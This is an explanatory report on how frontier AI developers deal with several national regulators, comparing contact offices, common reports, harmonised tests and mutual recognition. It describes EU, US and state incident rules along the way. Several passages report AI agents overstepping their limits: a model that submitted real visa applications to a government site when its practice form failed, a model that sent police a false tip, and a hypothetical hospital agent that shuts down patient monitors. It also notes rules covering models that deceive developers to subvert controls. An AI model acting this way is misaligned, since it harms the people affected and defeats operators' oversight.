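# Single Points of Contact and Mutual Recognition of Tests for Frontier AI Developers Facing Several National Regulators

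## What would a single point of contact for frontier AI developers be?

A single point of contact for frontier AI developers would be one office through which a company that builds the most capable AI models deals with authorities in several countries. More ambitious arrangements include a shared set of safety tests, an agreement by which one country accepts another's test results, or a single body that decides for every country. Governments would have to make very different commitments under each of these arrangements.

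OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own safety policy. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People use the same browsers and operating systems in London, Brussels and Sacramento, so such a capability concerns authorities in all three places on the day of release. The authorities involved each have their own questions and timetable. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, a California agency receives safety reports, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test new models.

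Some governments have acknowledged the mismatch. In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten AI companies backed the Paris call, a declaration that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States and China had not signed.

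### Developers, evaluations and testing before release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) applied the word "frontier" to highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Several lawmakers chose computing power as the criterion because it is easier to measure. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The European threshold is 10^25, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A company whose largest model falls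 between the two thresholds is a frontier developer under the European rule but not under California's. Regulators sharing a single point of contact would therefore need to agree even on which developers may use it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), which now calls itself the AI Security Institute (AISI), listed four techniques:

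- automated question sets, which give a broad but shallow first reading of a model's abilities;
- red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model and try to break its safeguards;
- human uplift studies, which compare what a person could do with the model and with existing tools such as web search;
- agent evaluations, which test models that plan and act semi-autonomously.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body, which may be private, tests a model before the developer releases it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested an earlier OpenAI model before launch. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model outscored every previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks. California's law allows for such testing because a developer does not "deploy" a model when it gives a third party access mainly for evaluation.

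### Regulators and testing institutes

Britain and the United States launched government AI testing institutes at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office followed in early 2024, according to CSIS's chronology. Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own soon after. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies in what became the International Network. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

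Most of these bodies are not regulators, because they have no legal powers over companies. The AI Office, by contrast, can request information from model providers and apply sanctions to enforce the AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. A testing institute without such powers depends on the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department, and it receives models before release under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

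In 2024 AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, said that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system "safe", and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. Now the AI Security Institute, it says elsewhere that its results are not "government safety certificates". On 12 October 2026, it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

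An institute can still change what a company does. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that all of them were fixed before the launch. But OpenAI could have declined the test. AISI also does not issue approvals, so other countries could adopt its measurements but not an approval.

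The AI Office is mainly a regulator, but it also has a safety unit with a testing role much like an institute's.

### Five arrangements, and one test result

Biological risk is a convenient example because developers publish a lot about how they assess it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions from SecureBio. Human virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, about the level of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra also exceeded the threshold on two of three other tests of practical laboratory knowledge, so OpenAI treated it as "High" risk in biology. None of four harder tests, on designing novel threats, put it in the "Critical" category. OpenAI ran these tests and SecureBio ran some of its own, but it was OpenAI that interpreted the scores and decided which safeguards were needed.

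A hypothetical new model scores 60% on a virology test a month before its planned release. Countries A and B each have a regulator that can delay the release, while Country C has only a testing institute. If the three countries have no arrangement with each other, the developer prepares three submissions, all three bodies may ask to run their own test, and A may permit something that B forbids. The table shows what would happen after the 60% score under five alternatives, starting with the one that requires a state to give up the least authority.

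| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who reads the result | Who decides | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contact office | The developer, then A, B and C if they wish | A, B and C, after the office forwards it | A and B, separately | Repeated paperwork |
| One common report | The developer, then A, B and C if they wish | A, B and C, in one format | A and B, separately | Repeated paperwork |
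| Harmonised testing | A, B and C, by the same method | A, B and C, with comparable scores | A and B, separately | Repeated testing, in part |
| Mutual recognition | One of the three, once | The tester in full; the others accept its finding | A and B separately, unless they also accept each other's decisions | Repeated testing |
| Lead authority or joint body | The lead or joint body, or a tester it chooses | The lead or joint body | The lead or joint body, for all | Conflicting decisions |

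With one contact office, the developer sends its score once, and the office passes it to A, B and C. The staff don't need to know any virology. The states keep all their powers, but the saving is small because their rules still differ. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents, while the limits in California and in the EU's code of practice vary with severity. California ordinarily allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. An office can forward an incident notice to every regulator, but it cannot make their deadlines the same.

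The EU already uses the phrase "single point of contact" for something else. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to name one. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, a federal agency, whose *Single Point of Contact* describes a central contact for the AI Office and the authorities of the member states. That makes 27 offices whose main task is to connect authorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that officials consider these offices important but concede that there is no quick solution to the differences between national authorities.

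With one common report, regulators A, B and C must agree on what to ask, and the developer fills in a single form. For the virology score, they would want to know which version of the model the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how the developer counted questions that the model refused to answer. Any of the three can still ask further questions or request a test of its own. Each gives up some freedom to design its own form, which is a minor concession unless a national statute prescribes the form's contents.

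**Harmonised testing.** Regulators that agree on a common form may still use different test methods, and small differences in method can reverse a result. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, to avoid underrating a model that knows an answer but withholds it, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions from the score. Two authorities using different scoring rules could therefore disagree about whether identical transcripts put a model above the warning line.

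CSIS warned in 2024 about companies having to prove a product safe by "10 different metrics from 10 different jurisdictions", and suggested a common scale on which each government sets its own required level. One government could then accept a 60% score given strong safeguards while another insisted on a delay, but both would mean the same thing by 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of standardisation between the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

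Harmonisation makes a repeated test easier to prepare for and harder to justify, but doesn't prevent it. It also creates a secrecy problem, because a question set held by ten governments is presumably easier to leak than one held by a single government. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own because models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

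Institutes that share a test do not necessarily have an equal say in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of three joint exercises by the institutes, records who had authority over a test's design separately from whether and how each institute ran the models. Country C might run the common virology test faithfully without having had any say in its questions.

Under **mutual recognition**, one body runs the virology test and the others accept its finding in place of their own. How much authority they give up depends on what they accept. If B accepts only A's score, it gives up the right to insist on its own test but can still forbid the release. If B accepts A's decision, it gives up most of what a regulator does. An agreement that is vague about this is likely to be read both ways.

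Country C's institute may well be the best tester of the three, but if it works on the terms the AI Safety Institute set out in 2024, it gives no warranty that its findings are accurate and does not present them as a comprehensive safety assessment. A regulator that relied on those findings would carry the whole legal risk.

**A lead authority or joint body.** Under a lead authority, A's regulator also handles the case for B and partly exercises B's powers. Under a joint body, the countries create a new institution to make the decision. Either way, there is a single decision on release, and this is the only one of the five arrangements designed to rule out conflicting decisions from the start. Country C would first have to pass a law, since its institute has no power over releases that it could transfer.

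The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed something similar in memos. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* summarises the proposals as a single US-led body that would set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Every other country would have to transfer a large amount of authority to that body, quite possibly without a vote.

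### The arrangements are separable

Governments don't have to adopt the options in the table in order. A government can adopt mutual recognition without setting up a contact office, or set up a contact office without agreeing on any tests.

California's law contains a working mechanism of the first sort, but it covers only incident reports and only the relationship between the state and the federal government. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as compliant for as long as it does. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law. The federal rule need not require developers to report to California, and the Office must withdraw the designation if the rule's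 standards are no longer equivalent or stricter. This recognition is unilateral, since the federal government accepts nothing from California in return, and the law, in AGORA's copy, creates no joint office or common form.

A single point of contact could also exist without mutual recognition of tests. A contact office could forward the results of three incompatible virology tests to three regulators indefinitely, and the developer would deal with only one office but still have to do as much testing as before.

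Different complaints therefore need different proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will object to three things: giving access in many tailored ways, supplying the same information repeatedly, and waiting through rounds of evaluations that yield the same evidence. A common report would address the repeated supply of information. The other two problems require harmonised testing or recognition of results, and a contact office would do little to solve them. None of the three objections is about conflicting decisions, so governments could address them all while each keeping the power to refuse a release.

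## Which authorities does a frontier developer answer to, and what does each require?

In early December 2026, a large American developer selling a frontier model worldwide owed binding safety duties to the European Commission and the state of California. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea and China also have binding rules, while the British government and, for most purposes, the US federal government rely on developers' consent. These authorities want similar documents. They differ more in which events a developer must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

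### The European Union

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models by training compute. A provider whose model is trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, according to CSIS. If the model reaches 10^25 operations, or the AI Office designates a smaller one, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 operations, so the notice may be due long before release.

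The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. More is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies sign voluntarily and can then use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each new model around the time of release. The report describes the model and its intended behaviour, the risks the company looked for, the test results and the safeguards, and it must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. According to CSIS, signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find adequate experts.

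In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that a company can satisfy the Code while disclosing little. The Code names the stages of development at which a company owes disclosure, but lets the company decide what is relevant and how to describe it. If she is right, another country would find it hard to rely on a Model Report, because two companies' reports on the same risk need not contain comparable information.

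These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model for that purpose. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, including withdrawal of the model from the European market. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

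Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

A developer that also sells finished products may have a second European reporting duty. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives its deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, added an Article 75(1a) that carries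 over the same deadlines and fines. Article 75 deals with products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the change matters most to developers that sell their own applications.

### The US federal government

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. CAISI had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The order declared that the United States was not creating a licensing regime, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

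The same month, the government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models and told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called the second intervention the clearest sign that a licensing regime now existed in practice. He also observed that officials had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. A developer in that position can't prepare a complete application in advance, because nobody has told it what it must prove.

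The federal demand for incident reports followed a test in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident to the government in October.

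The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relayed an Axios report that the Force considered this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The Force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

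Later events make the obligation look less firm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials discussed no new laws or rules at the Force's first official meeting on 15 October. The Force's leaders had warned that week that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but the notification system did not exist yet. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, got the job of building it. In its report on a 17 October interview with the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, MeriTalk described mandatory reporting as something the Force was still considering (*AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

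Michael told a meeting on 12 November about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also discussed protecting those who report incidents, although accounts differ on who would benefit. CNA mentions operators of critical infrastructure, while Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. In both accounts, the administration was moving from threats towards incentives. The Force's recommendations are due in February 2027. Until it settles the details, developers are instructed to report "immediately" but have no common form or stated penalty.

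Six companies also have commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a one-page document that creates no enforceable federal requirements but calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to track problems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord gives the government no legal remedy if they miss either date.

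### California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that are above its 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and it must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

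It isn't clear how many models these thresholds cover. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both figures are probably too low because developers often keep their training compute secret. Even so, the gap between the European and American thresholds appears to affect many models.

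In a passing comparison, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds the text of New York's RAISE Act nearly identical to that of California's law, with penalties in New York rising to $3 million for repeat violations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that New York also adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident". An earlier version of the RAISE Act had tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage. The two states still differ on the ordinary deadline for incident reports, but both shorten it to 24 hours in an emergency.

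Illinois's SB 315, approved in the first half of 2026, sets the same incident deadlines as California's law. Its main addition is a mandatory independent audit, whereas California and New York only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. According to Transformer, the audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether that framework is adequate for catastrophic risks.

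Congress could replace these state laws, but the president generally can't do so by executive order. A bipartisan discussion draft from June would have suspended state rules on the development of AI models for three years, in exchange for federal audits. In September, Mondaq, a legal news site, still described federal AI regulation as unlikely. Michigan and Massachusetts also have bills on frontier AI, and Michigan's would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

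### Britain, Asia and Australia

No British law requires a developer to submit a model to AISI, and Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. OpenAI has called for AI-specific rules in Britain with AISI at the centre, and a parliamentary committee wants to establish the institute in law. But Mondaq reported that, as of mid-September, the government had not published a consultation on a bill.

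*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found 44 AI governance provisions in the UK and 45 in Australia, but only two in each country dealt with serious incident reporting. Across all the jurisdictions it covered, 78 of its 105 records on incident reporting were confirmed absences of any provision. The other 27 include recommendations as well as legal duties. Australia's proposed law does not yet require developers to file anything.

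South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must name a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no fines.

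China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Its incident duties come mainly from cybersecurity law. *AI incident reporting a regulatory review*, an older survey, described the Cyberspace Administration's draft measure to consolidate scattered reporting duties and found no specific AI incident requirement in the country's main AI rules. The final measure took effect in November 2025 and requires network operators to report serious incidents within hours. American companies that do not offer their models in China are largely outside these rules.

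Most of these requirements are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to a summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

| Authority | Legal basis | Who is covered | Documents | Tests | Incident deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated ones | Technical documentation; Model Report for signatories | By the company and, under the Code, usually outsiders; the Commission may run its own | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
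| US federal government | June 2026 order; October 2026 demand | Volunteers for testing; all AI companies for incidents | No common form | By CAISI, voluntary | "Immediately" | None stated |
| California | SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries | By the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million |
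| New York, from January 2027 | RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue test as California | Framework and release report | By the company | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Frontier developers | Framework and independent audit | By the company; the audit checks its framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Amount not confirmed |
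| UK: AISI | Voluntary agreements | Developers that agree | None required | By AISI, voluntary | None | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Risk-management results | By the company | No fixed number of days | Up to 30 million won |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | AI businesses | None fixed | None required | None | None |
| China | Generative AI and cybersecurity rules | Services offered in China | Security assessment and algorithm registration | Security assessment | Hours, for serious cyber incidents | Under cybersecurity law |

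### What counts as an incident

The deadlines apply only to reportable events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that under both the AI Act and SB 53, companies mostly have to report only events that have already caused harm. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU Code goes further than the Act by treating the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer whose weights were stolen without any known injury would have five days to tell the AI Office but might not have to report the theft to California.

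A practical problem with waiting for harm before reporting is that a developer may know that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that it has lost control of its weights, but be unable to see what happens next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* therefore recommends reporting before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see both the danger and its results. SB 53 has one trigger of this kind, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls. The trigger excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

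Federal guidance is much broader, but it is voluntary. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. An incident can qualify without causing outside harm. The guidance also defines near-misses and provides channels for reporting them. But it doesn't treat an attacker's manipulation of a model as the primary cause of a control incident, because somebody did instruct the model.

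The Anthropic visa application episode fits the federal definition well because the model was told to work on a practice form but ended up using a live government service. Nobody died or was injured, though, and the published accounts do not describe a model deceiving its developer, so the episode was probably not reportable in California or the EU, nor would it have been under New York's definition.

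Timing causes problems even when the definitions agree. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer writes that the company detected this in late September and notified the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report two months after an event and still meet the deadline.

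### One release and one serious incident

Suppose that an American company releases a model on 1 February 2027. It has revenue above $500 million, trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and has signed the EU Code. Suppose too that all three state laws apply to it. The company's filings for the release would be:

- **Notice to the Commission**, within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 operations. No American authority wants this notice.
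- **Model Report to the AI Office**, around the time of release. The test results and description of safeguards can also serve for the American documents. The analysis of specifically European risks can't.
- **Framework and transparency report for California and New York**, published on the company's website. One text should serve for nearly all of both, with redactions for trade secrets and security.
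- **Framework and independent audit for Illinois**. The framework can be the same, but the audit is extra.
- **Summary of internal-use risks to California's Office of Emergency Services**, normally every three months. It draws on the same risk assessments but covers models that the public may not have seen.
- **Access for CAISI and AISI**, before release, if the company agrees. They need the model itself more than a document.

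Hospitals in several countries use an agent built on the model to maintain their computers. A month later, on 1 March, the agent shuts down patient monitors that it had no instruction to touch. One patient dies in Lyon and another is injured in Sacramento. The developer learns of this at 9 a.m. and knows that the agent is still running in other hospitals, including some in New York and Illinois.

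- **Immediately:** the federal government. A short factual account would do, since no standard form exists.
- **By 9 a.m. on 2 March:** an appropriate authority in California, such as the police or a public safety agency, and the authorities in New York and Illinois. The 24-hour limit applies because patients are still in danger. All three can receive the same account.
- **By 3 March:** the AI Office, if the shutdown is a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If it is not, the death still has to be reported by 11 March. The AI Office wants more than the states do, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the company's response.
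- **By 9 a.m. on 4 March:** New York's oversight office, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, under the 72-hour rule. The account is the same again, with reasons why the event meets the legal definition.
- **By 16 March:** California's Office of Emergency Services and the Illinois authorities. California also asks whether the incident involved internal use of the model.
- **No deadline:** AISI, which the company may inform if it wishes.

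That makes up to seven notices required by law in 15 days, plus the federal one. Every recipient needs to know when the incident happened, which model was involved and what it did, so the company could write that account once. It would still need lawyers to decide whether a hospital's monitors are critical infrastructure, because the European deadline differs by eight days depending on the answer. Under the EU Code, the company is then expected to send further reports while the incident is unresolved and a final one afterwards. Those reports have to explain the cause.

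### Overlaps and conflicts

The European and American rules overlap most in what they require before anything goes wrong. CSIS identifies four measures that recur across them: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment, and steps to reduce the risks. A company can base these on one body of evidence. Some of the remaining differences are matters of form, and a company can handle them by following the strictest rule. For example, American laws generally require it to keep records for the life of the model plus five years, while the EU requires ten years. New York's 72-hour and California's 15-day reporting deadlines are also compatible, since a company can send both reports within 72 hours.

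Governments could remove some of these differences without weakening anyone's rules. If Michael's federal standards turn out to be at least as strict as California's, the state could designate them under SB 53 and accept reports made to the federal government. As of early December, no such federal standard was finished.

Other differences are substantive. The European rules cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American frontier laws leave out, so a report written for California would not address these risks. Illinois wants an auditor's opinion on whether a company keeps its promises, while the AI Office wants to know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The same auditor could examine both questions but would have to answer them separately.

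Direct conflicts, where obeying one authority means disobeying another, are rarer. The clearest potential conflict is over access to models. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the Commission demanded access to such a model under Article 92 during such a block, the developer could not obey both authorities.

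A useful incident report explains what failed and when engineers knew about it, but Hoefer points out that these details would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Federal agencies may agree to be lenient with companies that report, but that promise would not bind California's attorney general or the European Commission. A developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep even the federal report short.

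## Do single contact points or common reports already exist?

No existing contact point or common report lets a frontier developer deal with all its regulators at once. Several offices in the United States and the European Union have titles like "point of contact", and the OECD runs a questionnaire that AI companies anywhere can answer. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models on behalf of 27 countries, comes closest to being a single counterpart. The main American contact office can test a model but can't order a company to do anything, and by late 2026 it shared its job with several other parts of the federal government.

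### The American contact office and its neighbours

In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

Companies go to CAISI to arrange voluntary tests, and it leads only the unclassified ones, which mainly cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It is also supposed to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, so several agencies could in principle learn from one test. But the announcement does not require those agencies to rely on CAISI's findings or to stop approaching companies themselves.

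The renaming to CAISSI changed little. In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described the centre as industry's primary point of contact, with almost the same list of tasks as in 2025. The new name probably dates from around 30 September 2026, when NIST last modified *Super intelligence* (2017), its topic page on AI. Around that time, President Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

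The government around CAISI has changed more. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the design of the voluntary testing framework to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", partly on the basis of a classified test of cyber capabilities. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this decision goes to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as NIST. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the assessments might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. Both may be right, in which case CAISI would do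 some of the technical work and the NSA would decide which models are covered.

The order lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether its model is covered, but doesn't name an office to contact. The framework may name one, but the public can't check. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in early August that the framework was ready. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

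The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, works mostly as a coordinator. The order requires the other agencies to consult him on the framework and the choice of covered models, but it does not require any filings to his office. In MeriTalk's *Cairncross*, he described a lot of work across agencies and with industry to set up "pathways" for discussion, and said the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime". According to Shorouk News, he also discussed pre-release testing with Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 12 November.

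The Super Intelligence Force has the broadest claim to be the US government's single point of contact for AI companies. Trump's announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, tasked it with coordinating federal engagement with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. That overlaps with what Lutnick had assigned to CAISI. The six signatories of the White House accord met members of the Force on 3 December. CNA reports that they agreed to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 to review each company's compliance.

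The Force has little formal power. Under its charter, it reviews the government's existing channels for reporting breaches and hacks and recommends improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But its leaders have powers in their other jobs. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which was preparing for legal action against AI companies within days of the accord, according to Shorouk News. A company that speaks to the Force is therefore also speaking to the head of an agency that might sue it.

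Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memorandum of 13 October that makes the Justice Department's new AI task force the department's principal point of contact with the Force. The task force will also try to keep prosecutors in different offices from interfering with each other's work, which may spare companies some duplicate investigations. It is not a point of contact for developers, and companies can't file anything with it.

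Consider a company with a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. As of early December 2026, its federal contacts would be roughly these:

- for a voluntary test of biological or chemical risks, CAISI;
- for a ruling on whether the model is "covered", the NSA's director, through an unpublished process;
- for coordinating the repair of flaws that the model finds, a clearinghouse that the June order told the Treasury to set up;
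- for reporting an incident, a process that Emil Michael of the defence department was still designing for the Force;
- for commitments under the White House accord, if it has signed, the Force.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a more orderly approach in a letter to Kratsios and Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. As late as 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their limits. That is a fair description of the federal arrangements, but it overlooks the narrow binding duties in California and the EU.

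### The AI Office, the representative and the national contact points

The EU has a single contact point for developers, although the law doesn't call it that. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. A French or German authority that has doubts about a model can't open its own case under those rules, but it can ask the Commission to act.

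Suppose a German firm builds software for screening job applicants on a model from an American developer. A German authority investigating the software needs to know how the developer tested the model, but can't get the information. Article 75(3) allows the authority to send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which can compel the developer to provide access. The AI Office must then pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days of the request. The developer therefore deals with the AI Office even though the investigation is German. If the developer also sells a screening product built on its own model, the AI Office generally supervises that product too.

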